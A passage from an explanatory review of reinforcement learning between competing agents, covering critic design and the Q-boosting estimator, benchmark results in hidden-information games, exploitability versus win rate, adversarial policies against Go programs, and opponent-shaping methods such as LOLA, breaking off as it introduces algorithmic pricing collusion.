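This large benefit is compatible with the theorem that central critics add variance, because the theorem concerns critics that score each action directly. AlphaStar's critic instead estimates the value of a situation, and the learner compares that estimate with the later outcome. Suppose a poker player holds the queen, the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king, and both players always check. The player wins or loses 1 depending on the deal. A local critic values the position at 0, so the player's check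 looks good or bad by luck. A critic given both cards values the position at 1 or −1, which matches the result, so the check correctly scores 0. An exact local critic that scored actions directly would also give the check 0, but it would have to learn that value from the same lucky and unlucky deals.

PerfectDou took the same approach to Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players, the peasants, team up against a third, the landlord. The first to play all their cards wins for their side. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of self-play, describe this design as perfect training with imperfect execution, because the program has access to the hidden cards in training but not in play. PerfectDou beats DouZero, an earlier program that trained for about four times as many steps. The two programs use different learning algorithms, so this comparison doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

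### Why an exact critic still leaves noise

Most systems of this kind estimate advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual method in PPO. GAE starts from the one-step advantage estimate described earlier:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

It then adds the same differences for later moves, with weights that shrink:

Âₜ = δₜ + (λγ)δₜ₊₁ + (λγ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, the estimate relies entirely on the critic's value for the next state. At λ = 1, it is the actual return minus the critic's value for the current state, so errors in the critic's later values cancel out. A common choice is 0.95.

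Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, showed that GAE remains noisy even when a central critic knows the exact value of every state. They treat every chance event, such as a deal of the cards, as the move of an extra player. Each δ is then the advantage of the move that somebody actually made, so

Âₜ = A(sₜ, aₜ) + (λγ)A(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + (λγ)²A(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

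The first term is the quantity the learner needs. The later terms average zero, but most are nonzero in any one game, and their variances add. Suppose 20 more moves follow and each one raises or lowers the expected result by 0.2 at random. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, the noise in the estimate then has a standard deviation of about 0.57, nearly three times the effect of any single move.

In a single-agent problem, or a game like chess, this noise tends to fade as training goes on, because the policy can settle on the best move, whose advantage is zero. In games with hidden information, players usually have to keep randomising at equilibrium, so the noise persists.

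Fan and Farina illustrate this with matching pennies played in sequence. The matcher plays heads, and the mismatcher then chooses without seeing the matcher's coin. The critic correctly values the position after the matcher's move at 0, so the first difference is 0. The mismatcher's choice then decides the result, so the second difference is +1 or −1. With λ = 1, GAE gives heads an advantage of +1 or −1, although the true advantage is 0.

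### Q-boosting

Fan and Farina's solution is to calculate the average over future moves instead of sampling one of them. Their estimator, Q-boosting, uses a central critic Q(s, a) that estimates the value of each action in each complete state, including hidden cards. The value of a state is the average of these estimates, weighted by the probabilities with which the player to move chooses each action:

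V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summing over the actions a.

The difference for each move now compares the result with the value of the action taken, not with the value of the state:

δ⁺ₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ).

The estimated advantage is

Âₜ = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) + δ⁺ₜ + (λγ)δ⁺ₜ₊₁ + (λγ)²δ⁺ₜ₊₂ + …

In the matching pennies example, the exact critic gives +1 if the mismatcher shows heads and −1 if it shows tails. The result equals the value of the action taken, so every δ⁺ is 0 and the estimate is 0. If the critic were slightly wrong and gave 0.9 and −0.9, the estimate would be +0.1 or −0.1, a tenth of GAE's error.

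The first part of the theorem is that the expected policy update is correct for any Q-critic, however inaccurate, if λ = 1 and the current policies play the games. This is because the estimate subtracts Q for each later move and adds V for the state in which the player made that move. V is the average of Q over the player's choices, so the two terms cancel on average.

The second part compares Q-boosting with GAE at the same λ above 0, when GAE has an exact critic. If any position that can arise later contains randomly chosen moves of different value, a sufficiently accurate Q-critic gives Q-boosting the smaller mean squared error. It is accurate enough if its largest error is below

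√Γ / [(1 + γ)(1 + λγ + … + (λγ)^(L−1))],

where Γ is GAE's mean squared error and L is the number of moves left, counting the current one. For matching pennies the limit is 1/4, so the critic can be wrong by almost 0.25 when payoffs are ±1. In the example with 20 later moves, the limit is about 0.02. That is demanding, but the condition is sufficient and not necessary, so a less accurate critic may still help.

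Fan and Farina credit the idea of averaging over the next action to an older method, Expected SARSA. Their contribution is to show that GAE needs this averaging in self-play and to fit it into PPO. The resulting algorithm, Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization (VRPO), keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty that pulls the policy towards uniform play. The critic trains on games from the last 64 iterations, while the policies train only on the newest games. VRPO takes 4% to 9% longer per iteration than MAPPO, the version of PPO with a central critic.

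### Exploitability in three mid-sized games

Fan and Farina tested VRPO on three games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. In the abrupt version of phantom tic-tac-toe, players lose their turn if they choose a square that the opponent has secretly taken. Abrupt dark hex has the same rule, and the players try to connect opposite sides of a 3 × 3 board. In liar's dice, each player rolls two five-sided dice in secret and they take turns to bid on the total. Fan and Farina trained each method on about four million games per run, usually over five runs.

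The experiments compared VRPO with MAPPO, independent PPO (IPPO), magnetic mirror descent (MMD) and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO that trains its policy and critic in separate phases. The baselines did better than in the benchmark by Rudolph and colleagues. Under shared settings, VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than every baseline's. The table gives these results at λ = 0.95, and those from separate runs in which each method used its best of four penalty strengths.

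| Game | Settings | VRPO | MAPPO | IPPO | MMD | PPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hex | Shared | 0.079 | 0.125 | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.124 |
| Dark hex | Best penalty for each | 0.086 | 0.095 | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.110 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | Shared | 0.090 | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | Best penalty for each | 0.089 | 0.103 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| Liar's dice | Shared | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.116 |
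| Liar's dice | Best penalty for each | 0.099 | 0.114 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.108 |

VRPO is still ahead when each method uses its best penalty, but its margin over the best baseline falls to about 9% in dark hex, 14% in phantom tic-tac-toe and 3% in liar's dice, the last of which is within the noise between runs. VRPO is also more sensitive to its settings. With the weakest penalty, or with PPO's usual clipping range of 0.2, it does worse than all four baselines in every game. This fits the earlier theory that steps must be small relative to the penalty.

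MAPPO has a central critic and IPPO a local one, so comparing them isolates the effect of centralisation. Under shared settings, MAPPO is slightly ahead in dark hex and phantom tic-tac-toe and slightly behind in liar's dice, but these differences are close to the noise between runs. With the best penalties, MAPPO is clearly better in dark hex, about the same in phantom tic-tac-toe and worse in liar's dice. VRPO also has a central critic, so its lead over MAPPO can't come from centralisation alone.

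At λ = 0, GAE uses only the one-step difference, so it picks up no noise from later moves. MAPPO did better there than at λ = 0.95, with exploitability of 0.106 in both dark hex and phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.104 in liar's dice. IPPO did much worse at λ = 0 in the first two games, at 0.180 and 0.220, presumably because a local critic's one-step estimates are too inaccurate to rely on. A central critic therefore helps a learner that depends on it heavily, but at the usual λ much of that help is lost in the noise from later moves, as Fan and Farina's argument predicts.

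At λ = 0, the Q terms in Q-boosting cancel, leaving rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the same formula as MAPPO's. VRPO still did better, with 0.080, 0.090 and 0.092. The remaining gap is about half of the gap at λ = 0.95, so roughly half of VRPO's advantage over MAPPO comes from removing the noise of later moves, and the rest must come from better value estimates. VRPO calculates the value of each state from the current policies, while MAPPO's critic has to learn it again after the policies change. VRPO's critic also trains on a larger store of games, although Fan and Farina found that the size of the store made little difference.

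### Dou Dizhu and poker

VRPO also beat PerfectDou, the previous best program at Dou Dizhu. After about 2.65 billion training steps, close to PerfectDou's 2.5 billion, it won by an average of 0.152 points a game over 100,000 deals, with each side playing every deal from both positions. In the basic game the landlord wins or loses 2 points, and special combinations double the stakes. VRPO overtook PerfectDou after about 40% as many steps as PerfectDou used. VRPO beat DouZero by 0.286 points a game, while PerfectDou beat it by 0.141.

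PerfectDou learned with MAPPO, but the two programs also differ in their networks, rewards and descriptions of the moves. Fan and Farina don't report a MAPPO agent with VRPO's network in this game, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from Q-boosting. The VRPO agent always played its most probable move in these matches, which makes it predictable. Beating two programs doesn't show how well it would do against an opponent who studied its habits.

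Q-boosting has to evaluate every legal action to calculate an average, which would be slow in a game with 27,472 possible moves. Fan and Farina split each move into smaller choices, such as the type of combination and then its rank, so that no choice has more than 35 options.

Fan and Farina trained an agent on about 330 million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Over the first 10,000 steps, the advantage estimates varied much less with VRPO than with MAPPO or IPPO. The agent won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program. Fan and Farina don't consider this a decisive win. They stress that the agent played without search or a preset list of bet sizes, both of which most strong poker programs use. The game is too large for them to compute the agent's exploitability.

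### Where the opponent's policy is necessary

The methods in this section need different amounts of the opponent's data during training.

| Method | Opponent's observations | Opponent's policy |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | No | No |
| MAPPO | Yes | No |
| MADDPG | Yes | Yes, or a fitted model of it |
| VRPO | Yes | Yes |

Where the opponent moves, Q-boosting calculates V(s) as an average over the opponent's possible actions, so the learner needs the probability of each action given the cards the opponent held. VRPO also recalculates these averages from the current policies while it updates them. In self-play, the developer already has these probabilities, so getting them takes almost no extra work, but two firms that train against each other would have to exchange their networks.

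A firm that trains alone could still average over its own future actions, using a local critic that scores each action. But this would remove little noise near equilibrium. An equilibrium player randomises only between actions with the same expected value given what it knows, so the choice between them hardly changes its expected result. The remaining noise comes from the opponent's moves and the hidden cards, and the firm can average over that only by playing more games.

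## Results in large games and against new opponents

Programs with local critics can still play very well, and some play better than any human. But in most of them, one network plays both sides and learns from both players' experience, so their results don't show what two separate firms would achieve.

### Early tests of independent learners

The case for independent PPO (IPPO) began with cooperative games. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reported that IPPO could match leading methods with centralised training on a standard set of StarCraft battles. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, more cautiously calls IPPO a strong baseline in some cooperative tasks after modest tuning. The enemy units in the StarCraft battles follow the game's built-in script, so the battles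 don't test IPPO against opponents that learn.

Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2022), in *Investigation of independent reinforcement learning algorithms in multi-agent environments*, did test competition. They trained six algorithms for 12 million steps on each of three two-player Atari games, then played them against one another. The six included DQN, which does Q-learning with a neural network, and DRON, which adds a model of the opponent to DQN. The table gives the share of games each algorithm won.

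| Algorithm | Type | Boxing | Pong | Space War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Independent | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| PPO | Independent | 68% | 36% | 52% |
| DRON | Models the opponent | 84% | 90% | 68% |
| MADDPG | Central critic | 54% | 28% | 72% |
| MAPPO | Central critic | 64% | 40% | 66% |
| MAPPO with memory | Central critic | 64% | 24% | 76% |

A draw counted as a win for both players, which is why the averages for Boxing and Space War are well above 50%. Independent DQN came first or second in Boxing and Pong and stayed close to the leaders in Space War, where players have to predict missiles that bounce off walls. Independent PPO did much worse. Lee and colleagues ran every algorithm with its default settings and note that PPO is very sensitive to these.

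The comparison favours independent learners more than most real contests would. Both players see everything in all three games, so a central critic has no hidden information to add. The two players also shared one network, so each learned from the other's experience, which separately owned learners wouldn't do. Separately owned learners also wouldn't need the label that Lee and colleagues added in Pong to show which paddle the network controlled. Without it, nearly every algorithm failed to learn the game.

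### Seven algorithms in five games

Games with hidden information are a harder test, and for years most researchers assumed that ordinary self-play with PPO would fail in them. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the problem was poor tuning. PPO with an entropy bonus closely resembles magnetic mirror descent (MMD), so they reasoned that if MMD works, PPO should too.

To test this, Rudolph and colleagues needed games large enough to be interesting but small enough to compute exploitability exactly. They chose liar's dice, the abrupt versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 dark hex, and the classical versions of both, in which a player who picks an occupied cell picks again. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information states (situations that look different to the player about to move), compared with 936 in Leduc poker, which earlier papers often used. They stored the games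 in a form about a thousand times more compact than the full game tree, which cut the exploitability calculation to under two minutes on ordinary hardware.

They compared seven algorithms:

- PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), which they class as generic policy gradient methods;
- neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains a best response to the average of its own past policies;
- policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method of Lanctot and colleagues, which trains each new policy against an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones;
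- ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation;
- regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD).

Rudolph and colleagues had predicted the winner, so it matters how they tuned the algorithms. For each algorithm in each game they drew 50 random settings, mostly by multiplying each default by a power of two between 1/8 and 8. They trained each setting three times for 10 million steps, which makes 5,250 runs. They then trained each of the five best settings for each algorithm in each game ten more times with new random seeds, for another 1,750 runs. The new seeds prevent a setting from looking good only because it was lucky in the first round. All seven algorithms used networks of the same size, and the 7,000 runs took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

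None of the four specialised methods outperformed the generic ones. ESCHER was never competitive and PSRO rarely was. NFSP and R-NaD came close in a few cases but usually did worse. PPO, PPG and MMD were about equal in exploitability and in play between the trained policies. Rudolph and colleagues also gave PSRO up to 20 times as long to train each best response. PSRO did no better, and in the four board games at least half of its settings were still completely exploitable.

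The strength of the entropy bonus had a large effect. Average results were best with values between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries run from 0 to 0.01. This fits the theory that PPO with a weak entropy bonus and large steps is prone to cycling, and it may explain why PPO looked so poor in earlier papers. In MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, adds that it was hard to tell which algorithms worked because the field hadn't built the tools to evaluate them rigorously.

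A method can do better than the alternatives without playing near equilibrium. In abrupt dark hex, discounted counterfactual regret minimisation, which works through the whole game with full knowledge of the rules, reduced exploitability to 0.001 after 512 iterations. MMD with a neural network had an estimated exploitability of about 0.20 in the same game after 10 million steps. VRPO, which uses a central critic, later reached about 0.08 with longer training.

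Rudolph and colleagues present the superiority of policy gradients as a strongly supported hypothesis, not an established fact. Four of their five games are close relatives, and they tested only one version each of fictitious play, PSRO and neural regret minimisation, though dozens exist. Better settings for the losing methods may lie outside the range they searched, and preliminary experiments suggested that every algorithm keeps improving after 10 million steps.

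They don't specify what information their critics received, but the critics were probably local. Their PPO program adapts the one in OpenSpiel, a standard library of games and algorithms, where the critic takes the same input as the policy, and their MMD program is a modified copy of their PPO program. But a single network played both sides in every method except NFSP and PSRO, which kept a separate model for each player. NFSP and PSRO did badly, but they also differ from PPO in almost every other respect, so their results can't show whether separate networks hurt performance.

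### A local critic in a real-time strategy game

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players build armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base. Players see only their own squares, adjacent squares, and a scoreboard of each side's total army and land. Both move at the same time, every half second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play it using PPO with an entropy bonus and a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing.

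The critic is local, as one network produces both the move probabilities and the value estimate from the player's current view, a memory of what it has seen and the history of the scoreboard. The current version of this network always plays both sides, with no store of past versions, and both players' data from every game are used in the update. An earlier learning program for the game needed imitation of expert players, hand-designed rewards and a population of three models.

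The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs. Because an untrained agent almost never captures a distant base by accident, training started with the two bases a few squares apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. Straka and colleagues then entered it on the public one-on-one ladder for two months, and it came first in all ten weekly standings.

| Opponents | Games | Won | Lost | Win rate |
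|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans on the ladder | 1,069 | 877 | 192 | 82.0% |
| Humans rated 100 or above | 158 | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 50 | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |

Mithraaaa and shimatetsu tied for the highest rating any human reached on the ladder in those two months. The agent also won all 13 of its rated games against the strongest hand-written bot.

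A local critic has to estimate what the fog hides, and this one seems to do so well. Straka and colleagues examined one of the network's attention heads, components that determine which parts of the board the network draws on. They divided the map into 64 parts and looked at turns after the two sides had met but before the agent had seen the enemy base. The head focused on the part containing the base on 32% of these turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. They do not claim that the head guides the agent's moves.

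The agent that played on the ladder used a running average of the network's parameters, not the final policy from training. Straka and colleagues updated this average after each iteration, θ̄ ← 0.999 θ̄ + 0.001 θ, so it covers roughly the last thousand iterations. Early on, the average was weaker than the current policy because it still contained so much of the untrained network. From iteration 4,000 it beat the current policy at every checkpoint in three large runs, by an average of 65 Elo points, or about 59% of games won. By iteration 39,000 the lead had fallen to 32 points, or about 55%.

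Averaging parameters isn't the same as averaging policies, so the theory of average play doesn't explain the gain. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average smooths out abrupt changes and retains the ability to handle opponents that the current policy no longer meets, but they leave the question open. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) describe a related method from Maidment and colleagues, who use the averaged network as the reference that the penalty pulls the policy towards. This gave lower exploitability than a pull towards uniform play in several benchmark games. Both methods suit competing agents, because each agent needs only its own past parameters.

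Lanier and colleagues also show a risk in starting some training games from positions that skilled players reached, a shortcut that helps make long games trainable. In a game with hidden information, this changes what a player can infer about the other side, so it can shift the equilibrium. They largely fix the problem by giving the network the type of start as an input. Straka and colleagues avoid it by running their last training stage with the distances between bases that occur in real games.

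### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the game has 10⁵³⁵ possible states. DeepNash, the first strong Stratego program, scaled R-NaD up to a neural network with one output for value and three for choosing moves. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking among the human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, says in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that he had never seen a program come close to beating an experienced player.

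The same network produces the value estimates and the moves, and it can't see the enemy's pieces, which suggests that the critic is local. The training still wasn't decentralised, because R-NaD's rewards depend on the opponent's action probabilities.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, went further with a program called Ataraxos. It learns by self-play, shrinking a penalty and the step sizes together, as in MMD. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more titles than any other player. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas the earlier industrial efforts had cost millions.

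One network supplies the moves and value estimates for both sides, so the critic again appears to be local. Ataraxos also uses a second network to predict the enemy's hidden pieces, and searches over those predictions before each move. This second network learns from the true identities of the pieces, which a developer has access to in self-play games. A firm that trained only on live games against a rival would see only the pieces that battles revealed.

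The match was also a mild test of exploitability. Sokota and colleagues told Niemeijer that the program wouldn't adapt to him, spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him $100 for each win on top of a fixed fee. He didn't find a reliable weakness, but twenty games is very few to find one in. A program learning to beat it would play millions.

### Why a high win rate is not low exploitability

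A ladder record averages over the opponents an agent happens to meet, whereas exploitability depends only on the worst possible opponent. Suppose an agent wins 82.5% of ordinary games but always loses to one odd plan, which ordinary players happen to use once in a thousand games. Its record would fall only to 82.4%, but an opponent who knew the plan would win every game. Straka and colleagues call their agent "superhuman" on the basis of four records that all average over opponents in this way: standings, ratings, ladder games, and matches against top players and bots. The 256 games against Mithraaaa gave one expert a long time to look for such a plan, but that is still a small search.

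Exploitability assumes an opponent who knows the agent's policy exactly. In poker, as Sokota explains to MIT, this opponent can't see the agent's hand but knows how the agent would play every hand it might hold. Few real opponents know that much. But if the agent's policy is frozen and anyone can play against it repeatedly, a learning program can work out much of it.

The gap is widest when an agent has trained against only one opponent. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one agent trained only against a fixed baseline player and then beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1. It lost 0.7 to 14.3 to a second agent of the same design that had trained with self-play. The researchers had hoped that practising in a learned simulator would prepare the first agent for unfamiliar opponents, but the result contradicted this.

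### Exploiters in Street Fighter

Self-play doesn't close the gap by itself. Ding describes a test in the fighting game Street Fighter, which first appeared in *FightLadder* (2024). The experiment trained agents for both sides of a match between two copies of the same character. It used five methods, all built on PPO and all starting from a policy that had learned to fight the game's hardest computer player:

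- IPPO, in which each side learns against the other's current policy;
- two-timescale IPPO, the method of Daskalakis and colleagues, in which one side takes much smaller steps;
- fictitious self-play, which picks opponents evenly from all past versions;
- PSRO;
- league training, which AlphaStar also used.

The researchers then froze the best agents from each method and trained a new PPO agent, the exploiter, against each one until the exploiter stopped improving. The table lists Elo ratings from matches among all the agents, and the exploiters' win rates, with the left-hand agent's figure before the right-hand agent's.

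| Method | Training steps (millions) | Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale IPPO | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Starting policy | – | – | 99% / 99% |

The two fighters are identical, so at equilibrium no exploiter could win more than half its games, but every exploiter won at least 88%. If a win pays 1 and a loss −1, the IPPO agents' exploitability is about 0.87 and the league agents' about 0.88, where 1 means losing every game. The left-hand league agent was rated 600 points above the left-hand IPPO agent, a gap that normally means winning about 97% of the games between them, yet the exploiters beat the two almost equally often. Differences of a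 few points between methods are within the variation across the three training runs.

People could exploit the agents too. The agents resisted some human attacks, but a player who crouched defensively and kicked low at the right moments beat them fairly consistently.

This experiment comes closest to two rivals training separately, because the left and right sides learned as separate agents, although they started from a common policy, which rivals would not. IPPO's ratings levelled off early and then oscillated, while the ratings of methods that stored past opponents kept rising. This counts against independent training as a way to become strong. But the league agents also trained for about 14 times as many steps, and the extra machinery barely improved robustness.

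The lack of a central critic is unlikely to be the cause. Both fighters are visible on the same screen, so the opponent's observations would have given the critic no new information. A player can't, however, see the move its opponent is choosing at that moment.

### Attacks on a frozen opponent

The Street Fighter agents are far weaker than the best human players, but *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) had already given reasons to doubt that stronger agents have fewer weaknesses. It studied simulated humanoid robots, trained by self-play, that wrestle or try to run past one another. The researchers froze a victim's policy and used PPO to train an attacker against it, for less than 3% of the time that the victim had trained.

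The attackers often won without playing the game well. Some collapsed on the ground in strange postures, and the victim fell over or wandered off. The victim did much better when the researchers hid the attacker's position from it. The attacker's body was acting as a misleading input that the victim had never seen in self-play.

KataGo, a Go program that learned through self-play, is a far stronger victim. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers that won more than 97% of their games against it, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save. Human amateurs can easily beat the attacker, KataGo can beat any human, and the attacker beats KataGo, so the three can't be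 ranked in a single order. A strong human player can also learn the method and use it without a computer's help.

Defending against the attack has proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions of the dangerous type, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new variants of the ring.

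Go has no hidden information, so KataGo's weakness can't come from its critic seeing too little. A more plausible cause is that self-play seldom produces such rings, so the network rarely trained on them. The same reasoning applies to Street Fighter, and largely to the simulated robots, which observe each other's bodies. These failures are therefore poor evidence against local critics, but better evidence that success in self-play, with any critic, doesn't guarantee success against new opponents.

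These results also show how much an agent can achieve against a frozen opponent when it learns only from local information, as the attackers did with the robots and in Street Fighter. The attack on KataGo also relied on access to KataGo's network, which the attacker could consult while planning its moves. A firm can run the same attack on a frozen agent before releasing it, without any data from a rival. However, the Go defences suggest that fixing the weaknesses it finds won't stop the next attacker.

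## Competition that is not zero-sum

Most rivals outside board games can gain or lose together, like drivers at a junction, or two shops that both earn more if neither cuts its prices. The guarantees for two-player zero-sum games do not apply to these games, and even a developer with everyone's data may be unable to compute a Nash equilibrium. A player can still secure its minimax value without seeing its rival's data, but that value may be low. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it is the payoff a player gets when both defect.

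Independent learners may fail to cooperate when cooperation would make them all better off, or they may cooperate in ways that harm people outside the game, such as customers.

### Learning to defect

Researchers usually study the first problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which staying silent counts as cooperating and informing as defecting. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use a version in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other −3. A player's payoff in each round is therefore

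−2 − x + 2y,

where x is 1 if the player cooperates and 0 if it defects, and y is the same for the other player. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.

In a single round, defecting is always better. In a repeated game, players can react to each other's past moves, so cooperating can be better. Suppose the rival cooperates with probability c if the player cooperated in the last round, and with probability d if it defected. If the player's later moves stay the same, cooperating now lowers its payoff by 1 in this round and raises its expected discounted payoff from the next by 2γ(c − d), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.96, cooperating is better only if c − d is more than about 0.52. The difference is 1 against tit-for-tat, a policy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so cooperating is better there, but it is 0 against a rival who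 always defects.

Two learners who start with random policies rarely react to each other that strongly. If c and d were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the difference would exceed 0.52 only about 11% of the time. Both players therefore usually learn to defect. As each does so, c and d fall towards zero, which gives the other even less reason to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of independent gradient learners in 50 runs, with exact gradients and a memory of one round. The players averaged −1.98 a round, which is almost complete defection.

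These learners found an equilibrium, since always defecting is a best response to a rival who always defects. Their exploitability is close to zero, but no equilibrium of the repeated game gives either player a lower payoff. Tit-for-tat on both sides is also an equilibrium at this discount factor, and it gives each player −1 a round. A repeated game can have infinitely many equilibria, and the learning rule determines which one the players reach.

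### Learning that anticipates learning

Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), the method of Foerster and colleagues, changes the learning rule. An independent learner improves its return against the rival's current policy. A LOLA learner improves its return against the policy the rival will have after its next learning step, and takes into account that its own policy affects that step. Write V₁ and V₂ for the two players' expected returns, θ₁ and θ₂ for their policy parameters, s for the learner's step size and η for the step size it assumes the rival uses. The update is

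θ₁ ← θ₁ + s ∇₁V₁ + sη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first gradient term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is the product of how much the learner gains when the rival's policy changes and how much the learner's policy affects the direction in which the rival learns.

In one round of matching pennies, V₁ = pq and V₂ = −pq, so the extra term for the matcher is −sηp. With s = 0.2 and η = 0.25, the matcher's update is p ← 0.95p + 0.2q. The penalty towards a fair coin in the earlier example gave the same update, so two LOLA players spiral in to the equilibrium. In a repeated version, Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA learners reached the equilibrium policy in 98.8% of cases and independent learners in none.

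In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the extra term is zero, because the rival gains 1 by defecting whatever the learner does. In the repeated game, the rival's gain from cooperating is 2γ(c − d) − 1, where c and d now describe how the learner reacts to the rival. The rival loses 0.23 by cooperating if c − d is 0.4, but gains 0.15 if it is 0.6. A LOLA learner therefore has a reason to reward cooperation and punish defection, which leads towards tit-for-tat. In the experiment, 81% of the LOLA learners' policies were consistent with tit-for-tat, and the average return was −1.06 a round.

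The table gives each learner's average return per round in a separate test.

| Learner | Against an independent learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A player does better by switching to LOLA whichever method the other player uses, but when only one uses it, that player gets more of the benefit. Foerster and colleagues also tried a learner that anticipates a LOLA opponent's learning step, and it did slightly worse against LOLA than LOLA did against itself.

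### What LOLA has to know

LOLA needs the rival's policy parameters and rewards, and an assumption about how the rival learns, so it is not uncoupled in the economists' sense. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that competitors usually hide their parameters, so they also tested a version that estimates the rival's policy from its observed moves.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" compares independent learners with two versions of LOLA in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents take every coin they can, both average 0. Independent learners collected coins of either colour. LOLA learners with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that had to estimate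 the parameters did so about 60% of the time, because errors in the estimates made their updates noisier and less accurate. The estimating version also still needs the rival's rewards. An agent can work these out in the Coin Game because it sees who takes which coin, but a company would find it harder to work out a competitor's rewards.

*COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes its opponent is an independent learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. Each player then expects to influence the other without being influenced itself, which earlier researchers called "arrogant" behaviour. The pair can then move away from good stable outcomes. COLA tries to make the two players' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes another remedy, stable opponent shaping, which blends LOLA with a more stable look-ahead method that has convergence guarantees.

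Advantage Alignment, from Duque and colleagues (2025), influences the rival through the value of its actions. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains how to fit it into PPO by changing the advantage estimate. With two players, the new advantage is

A*ᵢ = Aᵢ + βγ Sᵢ Aⱼ,

where Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the two players' advantages for the current actions, Sᵢ is the discounted sum of the player's own past advantages, and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the player and 1 for the rival, with β = 1 and γ = 0.96. If recent play has gone well for the player, so that Sᵢ = 1, the new advantage is 0.46 and cooperation becomes more likely. If it has gone badly and Sᵢ = −1, the new advantage is −1.46. The formula builds reciprocity into an ordinary learning rule, but the player still has to estimate the rival's advantages,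 which requires some knowledge of its rewards.

A learner can treat its rival's whole learning process as the game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies this idea to agents built on large language models. The rival updates its policy with PPO after every episode of 20 rounds, while the shaping agent updates only at the end of a trial, after it has seen several of the rival's updates. The shaping agent can therefore learn from experience which behaviour teaches the rival to play in the shaping agent's favour. This needs many trials, which a developer can run in a simulator against a stand-in for the rival, since a real competitor won't repeat its training for a rival's benefit.

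### Sellers who learn not to compete

Two shops that both keep their prices high are also cooperating, but their customers pay for it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether independent learners would find this outcome. Two sellers with similar products set prices at the same moment, over and over. Each unit costs a seller 1, and the first seller's sales are

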